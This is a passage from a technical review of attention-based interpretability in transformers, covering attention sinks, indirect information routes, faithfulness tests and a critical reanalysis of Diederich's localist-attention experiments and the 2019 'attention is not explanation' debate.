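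They ranked tokens by each measure, then set the values of the top- or bottom-ranked tokens to zero throughout the model. If a ranking is good, zeroing the top tokens should make predictions much worse, and zeroing the bottom ones should hardly change them. In four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, raw attention weights gave the worst ranking, multiplying by the norm improved it, and adding direction brought the largest gain. However, even contribution weights describe only one layer's output, and a later layer may not use it.

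### Attention sinks

A query's weights must sum to 1 even if none of the visible tokens is relevant to what the head does. Trained models tend to put the unused attention on a token with little meaning, known as an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the sink is usually the first token or a punctuation mark in language models and a patch of blank background in image models. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token received 52 per cent of all attention in a medium-sized version of GPT-2. In a typical prompt to the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters), almost 80 per cent of attention went to the first token, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025).

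One head in the language model Gemma 7B shows how a sink works. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker that opens every text. The apostrophe has the largest value vector of all the tokens available to the head and the marker has the smallest, so the head makes a big change after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains the small change with the triangle inequality, by which the norm of the head's output is at most Σ_j a_j‖v_j‖, where a_j is the attention on token j and v_j is that token's value vector. If 90 per cent of the attention is on a value vector of norm 0.1 and the rest is on value vectors of norm 1, the output's norm is at most 0.19.

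A sink distorts the mass of any block that contains it. In models that Barbero and colleagues trained without a fixed opening marker, the sink formed on whichever token came first, which can be an ordinary word. If a head puts 70 per cent of its attention on the first of 50 tokens and spreads the rest evenly, the first block of five has a mass of 72 per cent, about seven times its chance level. With the sink excluded, the block's other four tokens have 8 per cent of the remaining attention, which is exactly chance for four tokens out of 49.

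A sink can also hide concentration on a block. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the sink as an implicit gate, because a head that puts weight a_0 on the sink has only 1 − a_0 left for everything else. For example, a head might put 90 per cent of its attention on the sink, 8 per cent on the correct block and 2 per cent on the rest of the text. If the block would get 10 per cent by chance, its mass is below chance, even though it receives 80 per cent of the attention outside the sink.

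The attention sink at the first token affects entropy in the same way. In Llama 3.1 8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured an average entropy that corresponds to about three effective tokens. This rose to about 14 when they left out the first token, so most of the apparent sharpness came from the sink.

Excluding the sink from a measurement does not mean the model can do without it. Barbero and colleagues trained a model with the opening marker always first, then ran it without the marker. Its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, even though the marker is the same in every text and so carries no information about any particular one. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the sink's values point slightly away from those of other tokens, which they suggest cancels the drift from many small attention weights. When they shrank the sink's values to zero, predictions became worse. *On the Nature of Attention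 Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) also warns that a sink value with a small norm can still matter, because nearly every token receives it as a shared constant.

The correction is not necessary for every model. Barbero and colleagues trained small models, with about 120 million parameters, and found almost no attention sinks when the training texts were 128 tokens long, but more when the texts were longer.

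### Information that takes another route

Because earlier layers mix information across tokens, a head can attend to one block and pick up information from another. Suppose each sentence is a block in the text "Ana is a doctor. She works nights. Her name is". An early head may copy "Ana" into the vector at "She". A later head at the last token may then put all its attention on "She", in the second block, and pick up the name, which came from the first.

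The effect is large even when the copying is partial. Let a query in the upper of two layers put 90 per cent of its attention on block B and 10 per cent on an earlier block A. In the lower layer, B's tokens gave 80 per cent of their attention to A and the rest to B, and each new vector is an equal mix of the old vector and what attention brought in. B's vectors are then 40 per cent A. If values pass through unchanged, the query receives

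0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46,

or 46 per cent, from A. Barbero and colleagues prove a general version of this. The effect of an early token on a final vector is limited by a sum over all routes through the layers, in which each route counts for the product of the attention weights along it. One layer's attention table covers a single step of each route.

They also changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to the vectors of other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the opening marker, so one function of sinks may be to slow mixing. Mixing is a particular concern for Diederich's localist models. The penalty makes block mass highest in their late layers, but those layers receive vectors that the early layers could mix almost freely.

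Information can also bypass a head through the residual stream, the running total at each position to which every layer adds its output. If one head raises the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.2, the other heads raise them by 3.0 and the vector already in the stream raises them by 2.0, then the first head accounts for 4 per cent of the total increase, no matter how sharp its attention is.

A token can also matter without receiving much attention. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained small transformers on sequences in which each new token depended on the previous 12, divided into three groups of four. The current token received less attention than others of equal importance because the residual stream already supplied that token.

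### Blocks that the experimenter chose

If the training penalty used a certain set of blocks, high block mass on them shows that training reduced the penalty. The model might not have divided the text this way without the penalty.

Even without a penalty, a head that attends to nearby tokens will score well on any blocks of neighbouring tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and the four before it keeps 60 per cent of its attention in the current five-token block, averaged over the block's five positions. Its score is still 60 per cent if every boundary moves by two tokens. A head that follows the blocks, attending evenly to the visible part of its own block, scores 100 per cent with the original boundaries and 69 per cent with the shifted ones. Shifting the boundaries is therefore a quick way to test whether a head's attention depends on them.

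The earlier tokens may also have more than one correct division into groups. Yüksel and colleagues point out that different groupings, each with its own weights, can describe exactly the same sequences. Their models consistently learned non-overlapping groups, but when the groups in the data overlapped, the starting weights could influence which solution the model learned. A model that predicts perfectly and whose attention matches the experimenter's blocks may therefore have learned one of several equally good descriptions.

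### Where attention does equal relevance

*Transformer Learns Optimal Variable Selection in Group-Sparse Classification* proves that ordinary training can concentrate attention on the one relevant group, which is the best theoretical support for treating attention as a measure of relevance. Each input consists of D groups of random numbers, with one token per group. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers in one group, and the other groups have no effect on it. All the model's weights start at zero. By the end of training, every query places at least 1 − e^(−cD) of its attention on the relevant group, for some positive constant c, on all but a tiny fraction of new inputs.

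A calculation shows why the prediction loss is enough to concentrate attention. Suppose the model has already learned the right weighted sum and there are six groups. With even attention, the output contains five parts noise to one part signal and has the correct sign 63 per cent of the time. With 90 per cent of the attention on the relevant group and 2 per cent on each of the others, this rises to 98 per cent. Training can therefore reduce the loss only by moving attention to the relevant group. The proof also merges W_Q and W_K into one matrix, which allows training to move the weights away from zero. If the two matrices were separate and both started at zero, they would stay there.

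Several features of this problem make attention and relevance coincide, and deep language models lack them.

| In the proof | What it ensures | In a deep language model |
|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | A token's vector contains only its own group | Earlier layers have mixed in other tokens |
| One head, no residual stream, no feed-forward network | All information passes through these weights | Much of it takes other routes |
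| One shared value vector, groups of equal variance | A larger weight means a larger contribution on average | Value norms can differ tenfold within a head |
| Independent groups | No other group can stand in for the relevant one | Texts repeat and imply the same facts |
| The same relevant group in every input | The head always has something to attend to | The relevant words move, and sometimes there are none |

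The paper itself names deeper models, feed-forward networks and residual connections as open questions.

*Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to tasks where each output depends on the average of several tokens. It proves that a one-layer transformer recovers the right attention pattern and value matrix, and that its excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T training steps. In this model, attention depends only on token positions, not content, so it is the same for every input. It can therefore show which positions matter for the task, but not why two inputs received different answers.

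Zhang and colleagues also trained such a model to imitate the first layer of an image classifier on handwritten digits. The attention matched the pattern they expected except for patches at the edge of the image, which are almost always blank. A blank patch has a value of zero, so its weight doesn't affect the output or the loss, and training doesn't correct it. The attention weights there are meaningless even though the model does its task well.

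Attention can find every relevant group without showing which matters most. Yüksel and colleagues made some groups more important by multiplying them by larger matrices. At first all three heads attended to the most important group, and later each specialised in a different one. In one version, each group's matrix was 1.5 times as large as the next one's, so the first group's was 2.25 times as large as the third's. But a head that has learned its group perfectly has a block mass of 100 per cent whichever group it is, because the difference in importance is in the values.

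### Checks that turn concentration into evidence

Weighting attention by value norm, or by contribution, is the check that takes the least compute, because it doesn't require running the model again. If a block has 90 per cent of the attention but 10 per cent of the contribution, the head hardly used it for that output. A high contribution is better evidence that the head used a block than a high block mass is, but it covers only one head's output and doesn't show where the information in the block's vectors came from.

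Removing the block tests whether the model's answer depends on it. An experimenter can delete the block's words from the text, which removes them from every head in every layer, or set its value vectors to zero in a single head. Masking the block's attention weights makes the result harder to interpret, because softmax redistributes the block's share to the remaining tokens. If the block had 90 per cent of the attention, the other tokens' weights increase tenfold, and the output changes partly for that reason.

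The effect of removing an attended block should be compared with the effect of removing other blocks of the same length. If the probability of the model's answer falls from 0.80 to 0.30 without the attended block, but only to 0.75 when another block is removed instead, the attended block mattered. The comparison should leave attention sinks in place, since removing one can ruin the predictions regardless of the text's content. Removal can also miss a block that the model used. If two sentences both give the date of a meeting, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged.

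Swapping the block's content avoids some of these problems, because the text keeps its length and remains normal language. The replacement should change the fact being tested and as little else as possible. In the text about the doctor, an experimenter could change "Ana" to "Eva" and, separately, "works nights" to "works days". If only the first change alters the name the model gives, the answer depended on the first sentence, even though the later head attended only to the second. To find out whether that head carried the name, the experimenter would have to swap only the vectors it reads, a method called activation patching.

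## The localist language model experiments

Diederich trained language models with localist penalties in two studies from November 2025. The first, *AILA*, trained a small model from scratch with a group sparsity penalty. The second fine-tuned GPT-2 with a penalty on attention between blocks. In both, Diederich's preferred setting worsened prediction little or not at all, but it left attention about as spread out as it was without a penalty.

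### AILA

The *AILA* model has two layers and about 23 million parameters. It was trained to predict the next word in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from sequences of 64 tokens divided into blocks of five. A single number, the locality dial, scales the penalties on all blocks, from 0 (no penalty) to 1 (full penalty). Diederich trained separate models at five dial settings, with three random seeds per setting. The table also includes the effective number of tokens.

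| Dial | Entropy (bits) | Effective tokens | Pointer fidelity | Perplexity | Accuracy | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.18 | 145 | 1.07 | 4.66 | 84.1% | 6 |
| 0.4 | 7.17 | 144 | 1.33 | 4.67 | 84.9% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 7.14 | 141 | 1.61 | 4.65 | 84.7% | 6 |
| 0.8 | 7.01 | 129 | 2.23 | 9.81 | 76.6% | 4 |
| 1 | 5.36 | 41 | 5.40 | 8.51 | 79.4% | 5 |

The full penalty cut entropy by 1.82 bits and raised perplexity by 83 per cent. Attention was still far from concentrated on one block. Forty-one tokens would fill more than eight five-token blocks, and a head that attended only to one block would have an entropy of at most 2.32 bits.

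Diederich recommends a setting of 0.6, claiming that the model predicts better there than without the penalty and has clearer attention. Perplexity is only 0.01 lower, about a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. Entropy is only 0.04 bits lower, which reduces the effective number of tokens attended to from 145 to 141. Diederich suggests that this difference could decide whether regulators accept a model, but an auditor would find attention over 141 tokens about as hard to follow as attention over 145.

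Test perplexity was unexpectedly higher at the second-strongest setting, 0.8, than at the strongest, 1 (9.81 versus 8.51). If training found the best solution each time, a stronger penalty could never lower the training loss, and test perplexity would probably follow roughly the same pattern. The stopping rule may explain the difference. Diederich stopped training early once validation perplexity fell below 10, and both figures are just under that limit. The model at 0.8 also trained for the fewest epochs (passes through the training data). Some of the apparent increase in perplexity from localism could therefore come from shorter training. The rule also included a patience of seven epochs, which is hard to reconcile with convergence after four to six, so it is unclear when each run ended.

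### Entropy and fidelity above their limits

Most of the entropies in *AILA* are higher than the described model allows. A query that attends to 64 tokens has an entropy of at most 6 bits, but Diederich reports higher values at ten of eleven dial settings. With a causal mask, early queries attend to fewer tokens, so the average over 64 positions cannot exceed 4.6 bits, and the remaining value, 5.36 bits, is also too high.

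Diederich measured attention on samples of 200 tokens. If the model read all 200 at once with a causal mask, the average entropy could be at most about 6.2 bits, still well below 7.18. The figures would fit if every token could attend to all 200, including later ones, because the limit would then be 7.64 bits. They would also fit if the program had added the entropies of the two layers instead of averaging them. The average would then be 3.59 bits per layer, which is possible with 64 tokens and a causal mask.

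Diederich also reports entropy at eleven settings but reports training models at only five. The other six values must come from additional models or from changing something in a model after training. If they come from changes after training, the smooth rise in entropy as the dial is turned down does not show how training responds to the penalty.

Pointer fidelity is meant to be the share of attention on positions designated in advance, so it can't exceed 1, yet the reported values range from 1.07 to 5.40. Diederich explains that the anchors' importance weights sum to 1 within each block, so their total over several blocks can exceed 1. But a query's fidelity is the sum of its attention to each anchor multiplied by that anchor's weight. Because no weight is above 1 and a query's attention sums to 1, its fidelity can't exceed 1, however many blocks there are. For example, a query that puts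 60 per cent of its attention on an anchor with weight 0.5 and 40 per cent on an anchor with weight 1 in another block has a fidelity of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

The written formula also adds up over queries, which could produce values above 1. Over 200 queries, a total of 5.40 would mean an average of 0.027 each. Alternatively, the figures may be ratios to chance. The unpenalised model's 1.07 would then mean it attended to the designated positions about as much as evenly spread attention would, and the full penalty would raise this to more than five times chance. Under either reading, we can use the scores to rank the settings, but not to work out what share of attention reached the designated positions.

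### A perplexity far below that of other small models

A perplexity of 4.66 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between 4.66 equally likely words. Other small models do far worse on the same kind of text. *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints* (2025) has the closest set-up, with the same 64 words of context and nearly the same training settings on WikiText-2, the smaller version of the corpus. Its test loss was about 6.89, a perplexity of roughly 980. That model was seriously handicapped by seeing only about 80,000 training positions per epoch, but larger models with more training don't come close to 4.66 either.

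*Efficient Reasoning at Fixed Test-Time Cost via Length-Aware Attention Priors* (2026) reports a perplexity of 190 on WikiText-2 for a model with about 90 million parameters. It also lists 19.4 for the pretrained GPT-2 Large, which has more than 30 times as many parameters as the *AILA* model. In *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026), a transformer with 70 million parameters reached 21.09 after training on WikiText-103, which is about 50 times larger than WikiText-2. These protocols differ. The last two figures are for pieces of words, which are generally easier to predict than whole words, so *AILA*'s figure for whole words is more surprising.

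The 85 per cent accuracy is just as unusual. If a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right, a perplexity of 21 with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows it to predict at most 77 per cent of tokens correctly. Reaching that limit would require spreading the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, and real models are nowhere near this extreme. Diederich nevertheless describes 85 per cent as well short of leading models and credits them with "near-zero perplexity", although perplexity cannot be lower than 1.

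Judging by its parameter count, the model probably doesn't have a tiny vocabulary, which would make prediction easier. In a standard design with 256 features, two layers have about 1.6 million parameters. Most of the other 21 million would have to be in the tables that translate between words and vectors, making those tables large enough for around 42,000 words.

Padding could explain the figures better. WikiText has many short lines, such as headings. If the program filled these up to 64 tokens with a padding symbol and counted the symbol as a word to predict, most predictions would be trivial. If 78 per cent of the positions were padding, which the model predicted perfectly, and its loss on real words was 6.89, the same as the comparable model's, the average loss would be 0.22 × 6.89 = 1.52. *AILA* reports 1.54. Accuracy would be at least 78 per cent. I chose the share of padding to fit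 the loss, so the match does not show that this happened.

The test could also have leaked the answers. A model without a working causal mask can copy the next word from its input, which would fit the reading of the entropy figures in which every token attends to all 200. Passages from the test set may also have been in the training set. Any of these problems would lower perplexity at every setting, so the comparisons between settings may be more reliable than the absolute values. But padding would still distort the comparisons. The full penalty raised the average loss by 0.60. If only 22 per cent of positions held real words, the loss on those words would have risen by about 2.7, which multiplies perplexity by 15.

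### Fine-tuning GPT-2 with a depth schedule

The second study avoids several of these problems because it starts from a known model, the pretrained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads. Diederich fine-tuned it with the cross-block penalty on a single book, Diederich's own *The Psychology of Artificial Superintelligence*.

The length of each block depends on the text. A pretrained model computes a vector for each token in context, and the program compares each token's vector with its neighbour's. It places a boundary where the similarity drops, unless this would cut the text into too many fragments. For example, "the neural network" might form one block and "detected suspicious activity" the next.

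The uniform schedule sets the penalty strength to 1 in every layer. The linear, cubic and quintic schedules raise it from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last, with exponents β of 1, 3 and 5 respectively, so the quintic schedule delays the increase the most. Diederich reasons that people mainly need to understand the last layers, where the next-token prediction becomes final.

Each configuration ran with five random seeds. The table also gives the sum of the penalty strengths over all 12 layers and the rise in perplexity divided by that sum.

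| Schedule | Summed strength | Perplexity | Rise per unit of strength | Entropy (bits) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 7.51 | – | 2.42 | 0.119 |
| Quintic | 2.4 | 7.84 | 0.14 | 2.43 | 0.194 |
| Cubic | 3.3 | 7.92 | 0.13 | 2.47 | 0.363 |
| Linear | 6.0 | 8.28 | 0.13 | 2.50 | 0.432 |
| Uniform | 12.0 | 9.25 | 0.15 | 2.31 | 0.509 |

Fidelity here means roughly the share of attention that follows the block structure, so the scores are not comparable with those in *AILA*. Diederich favours the quintic schedule, which raised perplexity by 4.4 per cent. Another version of the paper reports perplexities of 7.57 without a penalty and 7.87 with the quintic schedule, a rise of 4.0 per cent. Perplexity varied more between seeds than between these two configurations, but the difference was consistent across pairs of runs with the same seed. The small increase is therefore probably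 real, at least for this book.

It is also low compared with other interpretable designs. *Differential Backpack Language Models* measured what it calls an interpretability tax for models that build their predictions from a fixed set of sense vectors for each word. The standard design had 17 per cent higher perplexity than an ordinary transformer of the same size, and an improved design had 12 per cent higher perplexity. But the quintic schedule also changed the model much less. Its attention entropy was 2.43 bits, against 2.42 without a penalty, or 5.4 effective tokens in both cases. Under the cubic and linear schedules, entropy was higher than without a penalty. Only the uniform penalty made attention more concentrated, and only slightly, from 5.4 effective tokens to 5.0.

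### Late layers or a weaker penalty

Diederich concludes that localisation works best in the last layers. The experiment can't establish this, because the schedules that concentrate the penalty in late layers also apply less of it overall. Perplexity rose by 0.13 to 0.15 for each unit of total penalty strength under every schedule, as one would expect if only the total mattered.

A fair test would compare the quintic schedule with two others that have the same total penalty across the 12 layers. One is a uniform penalty of 0.2 per layer, and the other is the quintic schedule reversed, with the full penalty in the first layer. If the original schedule gave lower perplexity than both at equal fidelity, the likely reason would be that it concentrates the penalty in the late layers.

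The quintic schedule is not an obvious choice even among the five configurations. The cubic schedule raised fidelity by 0.244, more than three times the quintic schedule's 0.075, and raised perplexity by 5.5 per cent instead of 4.4. Someone who considers fidelity a sign of interpretability should prefer the cubic schedule. Almost the only reason to choose the quintic schedule is that it changed the model least.

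The method of drawing blocks seems to matter far more than the schedule. With fixed windows of five tokens, perplexity under the quintic schedule was about 49.5, or 6.6 times the baseline. Diederich attributes this to windows that cut through phrases, and concludes that blocks must follow the meaning of the text. However, the fixed-window results come from early experiments, and the paper gives only approximate figures for them. Similarity-based blocks may also differ in length from the fixed windows, and longer blocks leave more attention unpenalised. A control with the same block lengths but randomly placed boundaries would show how much the meaning contributes.

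Restricting attention to nearby tokens does not have to hurt a model. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) trained models with the GPT-2 Small architecture from scratch on WikiText-2. When half the heads could attend only one position back, perplexity was 11.5 to 69.7 points lower than when every head could attend to all the preceding text, depending on the position encoding. Models with only local heads also sometimes did better than models with only global heads. These windows move with the query, whereas the first token in a fixed block cannot attend to anything before it. The test was small, which the paper gives as a reason for caution. Still, the results suggest that localising some heads and leaving the others free could be an alternative to penalising every head in a layer.

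### Do the blocks guide attention?

With the quintic schedule, about four fifths of the attention fell outside the blocks. Diederich considers this a strength, arguing that the blocks guide attention without confining it, so the model can attend elsewhere when the context requires it.

We can't tell from the average fidelity of 0.194 whether this is right, because the same average could come from loose guidance throughout the model or from tight binding in the last two layers. If the first ten layers, where the penalty is weak, kept the baseline fidelity of 0.119, the last two would need a fidelity of 0.57 to produce that average. That is higher than the average under the uniform penalty, which Diederich calls rigid. Only figures for each layer can distinguish the two cases.

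The paper works through one sentence layer by layer. Fidelity is lower in the last layer, which has the full penalty, than in the first, which has none. So the penalty did not bind attention tightly to the blocks in the last layer, at least for that sentence. The result also does not show that the blocks guided attention. Layers differ even without a penalty, so a test of the penalty's effect should compare the last layers of the penalised and unpenalised models. If fidelity were lower in the unpenalised model, the penalty would have had some effect.

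In the same sentence, the last token gives 58.4 per cent of its attention to the opening block, even though that block is the furthest away and attention to it is penalised most heavily. One possible cause is an attention sink at the first token. Sinks form even in very small models. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) found that a few positions near the start received almost all attention in both layers of a two-layer transformer that processed arithmetic-like expressions.

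An attention sink on the first token could persist despite the penalty. A head could avoid the penalty by moving its unused attention to the query's own token, but that token's value would then enter the output and might make the prediction worse. If the sink lowers the prediction loss by more than it adds to the penalty, training would tend to keep it. A sink would also limit fidelity, because a query in a later block that puts half of its attention on the first token can put at most half in its own block.

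Measuring attention to the first token separately from the rest of the opening block would test this explanation, as would putting an unrelated sentence in front of the text. If the attention moved to the new first token, it was a sink that had little to do with the opening block's content, and a reader would overestimate that block's importance. If it stayed on the original words, the last token was drawing mainly on the block that the penalty discourages most, and the penalty would have failed to localise attention in this sentence.

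Another version of the paper has a tidier example. At the word "alert" in the sentence about the hospital's warning system, 91 per cent of the attention stays in the final block, "triggering an automated safety alert". The language model Claude Opus 4.5 generated this example as an illustration, so its numbers are not measurements. The accompanying text also wrongly presents the attention at "alert" as the reason why the model predicted that word. GPT-2 uses the vector at "alert" to predict the next word, so the attention that helped to produce "alert" is the attention at "safety".

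### Faithfulness, adjustment and replication

Diederich argues that localist attention faithfully explains the model's output because attention is part of the mechanism that produces it. But attention is part of that mechanism in every transformer, including the unpenalised GPT-2, and this does not show that the block with the most attention had the most influence. Neither study removed or swapped a block to see whether the model's answer changed.

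Neither study asked people to use the attention patterns. Diederich acknowledges that entropy and fidelity don't measure interpretability directly, and proposes that AI safety experts judge whether the patterns highlight relevant concepts, leave out important context and agree with expert reasoning. Such a study would still need tests of faithfulness alongside it.

Both studies trained a separate model for each dial setting at which they tested prediction, so neither showed that users can turn the dial on a trained model, for example to make it more transparent during an audit. Even if users could, an auditor who turned up the dial would be examining a model that attends differently from the one that made the decision under review.

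Nobody appears to have replicated either study by early December 2026 or published follow-up experiments that year. Diederich cites a minimal "conceptual reference implementation" on GitHub and offers access to the training software on request, with patents pending. The code that produced the *AILA* figures would be especially useful, because it would show whether the model had a causal mask, how the program calculated entropy and fidelity, and whether padding counted towards perplexity.

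## Whether sparser attention points to the inputs that matter

The localist studies did not test faithfulness. Other researchers have tested it for sparse attention, mostly on small text classifiers and with sparsemax, entmax or an entropy penalty instead of a group penalty. In these tests, sparse attention was better than softmax attention at identifying the internal vectors that mattered, but not consistently better at identifying the input words that mattered.

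### Four ways to test attention against the input

Suppose a classifier reads the review "Thin plot, superb acting" and gives a probability of 0.90 that it is positive. Most of its attention falls on "superb". One way to check whether that word was the reason for the prediction is to compute a gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if the word's input vector changed slightly. Meister and colleagues measure each word's importance by dividing the norm of its gradient by the total over all words, so the importances sum to 1. This takes little computation, but a gradient describes only very small changes, and a word can have a small gradient even if deleting it would reverse the answer.

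Another way, called leave-one-out, is to delete each word in turn. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.55 without "superb", rises to 0.95 without "thin" and doesn't change without either of the others, the changes are 0.35 and 0.05, which total 0.40. The importance of "superb" is then 0.35/0.40 = 0.88, and that of "thin" is 0.12. Like removing blocks, this can miss information that the text repeats.

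Researchers often compare such a ranking with attention using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship. At 0.3, they agree on 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test a set of words together. DeYoung and colleagues made them standard in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Suppose the explanation is "superb acting" and the predicted class has a probability of 0.90 on the full text. If the probability drops only to 0.85 with just these two words as input, they are nearly sufficient. If it drops to 0.30 when they are removed, their comprehensiveness is 0.60. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness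 Improvement* (2023) rescales sufficiency so that higher is better, and averages both measures over explanations of different lengths because the right length depends on the dataset.

The number of words deleted matters particularly when testing sparse attention. Deleting 20 words usually changes the output more than deleting three, so a softmax model tested on its top 20 words would tend to score higher than a sparsemax model tested on its only three words with nonzero weight. If both are tested on 20 words, the sparsemax model's attention doesn't determine which 17 to add, because all its other words have a weight of exactly zero.

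The remaining test is to look for very different attention weights that produce the same output. If they exist, the original weights may not have been necessary. A central question in the 2019 debate was what finding such weights would prove.

### The 2019 debate

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, with an attention layer on top. The attention weights agreed only weakly with gradient and leave-one-out measures of each word's importance. For each text, they also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while leaving the output almost unchanged, and they often found very different weights. They argued that if two very different sets of weights lead to the same answer, we can't treat either as the explanation.

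In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but it rarely changed the decision. When they removed weights from the highest down, they often had to remove a large share before the decision changed. Rankings that included gradients required fewer removals. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is related to importance but is an unreliable measure of it.

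Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a model learns its attention together with its other parameters, so swapping in weights it would never produce shows little about it. Instead, they trained complete new models to make the same predictions as the original while attending as differently as possible. They partly succeeded, but when they gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately, the new weights helped it less than the original ones did. They also found that uniform attention worked as well as learned attention on some of the tasks, so those tasks cannot be used to test whether attention explains anything.

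Meister and colleagues later reran both kinds of search. With the rest of the model frozen, forcing attention away from its original pattern lowered accuracy by 3 to 18 percentage points. When they trained a new model, accuracy changed by at most 2 points, even though its attention differed from the original by nearly the maximum the measure allows. These results suggest that the trained model depended on its attention, but they also show that another model can do the task about as well with different attention.

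Much of the disagreement is about whether an explanation has to be the only possible one. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that an alternative model doesn't refute an explanation of the original. If a woman drove to work, that is still true even if she could have arrived at the same time by train. But this argument doesn't address the weak correlations or the results of Serrano and Smith, which concern the original model.

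In either case, the alternative models show that training can change where a model attends while its predictions stay the same. A penalty might therefore make attention sparser without making the model rely on fewer words.

### Sparse attention and the importance of words

Meister and colleagues tested whether sparsity would strengthen the weak relationship that Jain and Wallace had found. They trained models to classify the sentiment of long film reviews (IMDb), the sentiment of single review sentences (SST), and the topic of newsgroup posts (20News). For each task, they trained an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) and a transformer with two layers and one head per layer. These models are tiny by current standards, and the smallest training set had only 1,426 texts.

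In both designs, an encoder turns the words into one internal vector per position, and attention then selects among those vectors. Interpreting attention in terms of words therefore assumes that the vector at "superb" mainly represents "superb". Meister and colleagues tested this assumption by using gradients to measure how strongly each input word influenced each internal vector. They computed the entropy of that influence, scaled so that 0 means a single word determines the vector and 1 means all words influence it equally.

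| Model | Attention function | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LSTM | Sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer | Softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer | Sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In a 200-word review, an entropy of 0.72 corresponds to 200^0.72, or about 45 words with equal influence. Even if sparsemax selects only one vector, the reader still has dozens of words to consider. Meister and colleagues suggest that sparsity may encourage the encoder to mix words even more, but their figures don't support this. Sparsemax lowered the entropy in five of the six comparisons, although most differences were smaller than the variation within each group.

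They then varied the degree of sparsity with a function called sparsegen. Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, had introduced it to give sparsemax an adjustable setting. It chooses the valid weights p_j that minimise

Σ_j (p_j − s_j)² − λ Σ_j p_j²,

where s_j are the scores and λ is below 1. The second term rewards uneven weights when λ is positive and even ones when it is negative. Laha and colleagues show that the result is the same as applying sparsemax to the scores divided by 1 − λ, so 1 − λ works as a temperature. The scores in "The tea is cold" were 0, 2, 0.5 and 1 after the usual division.

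| λ | The | tea | is | cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| −3 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 (sparsemax) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A larger λ therefore makes attention sparser. One sentence in Laha and colleagues reverses the two extremes, but their formula and a later passage match the table.

To test whether sparse attention leads to a small set of decisive words, Meister and colleagues measured the entropy of the words' importance for the prediction at each λ. The correlation between λ and this entropy was negative in every case, from −0.41 to −0.94. They conclude that importance becomes more spread out as attention becomes sparser. But if λ rises with sparsity, a negative correlation contradicts this conclusion, because it means that entropy falls and importance becomes more concentrated.

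The conference version by Meister and colleagues has the same sentence and the same minus signs, and the appendix to the longer version has no other figures for this correlation. Since the sentence is an inference from the table, the printed numbers take precedence, and they show the opposite. The sentence could still be true if the table has a sign error, but the entropies for internal vectors also tended to fall with sparsemax, which makes the printed signs more believable.

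In either case, the entropy of word importance stayed high at every level of sparsity, so even when attention was very sparse, no small set of words determined the answer.

Meister and colleagues also found that the correlation between attention and word importance fell as λ rose. If sparse attention were a better explanation, the correlation should have risen. However, they plotted this only for IMDb, and the full comparison in the appendix is mixed. Each cell below gives Kendall's τ with softmax, then with sparsemax.

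| Model and dataset | Attention and words (gradients) | Attention and words (leave-one-out) | Attention and internal vectors (gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.77 → 0.98 |
| LSTM, 20News | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 0.78 → 0.98 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.35 → 0.34 | 0.80 → 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.76 → 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.14 | 0.62 → 0.76 |
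| Transformer, SST | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.89 → 0.88 |

For words, the correlation fell in seven of twelve comparisons and rose in the other five. The largest fall was for the transformer on IMDb, and the largest rise was for the LSTM on SST. Across the three tasks, sparsemax had no clear effect on how well attention pointed to the words that matter. The claim that sparsity makes attention less faithful is based mainly on the IMDb results.

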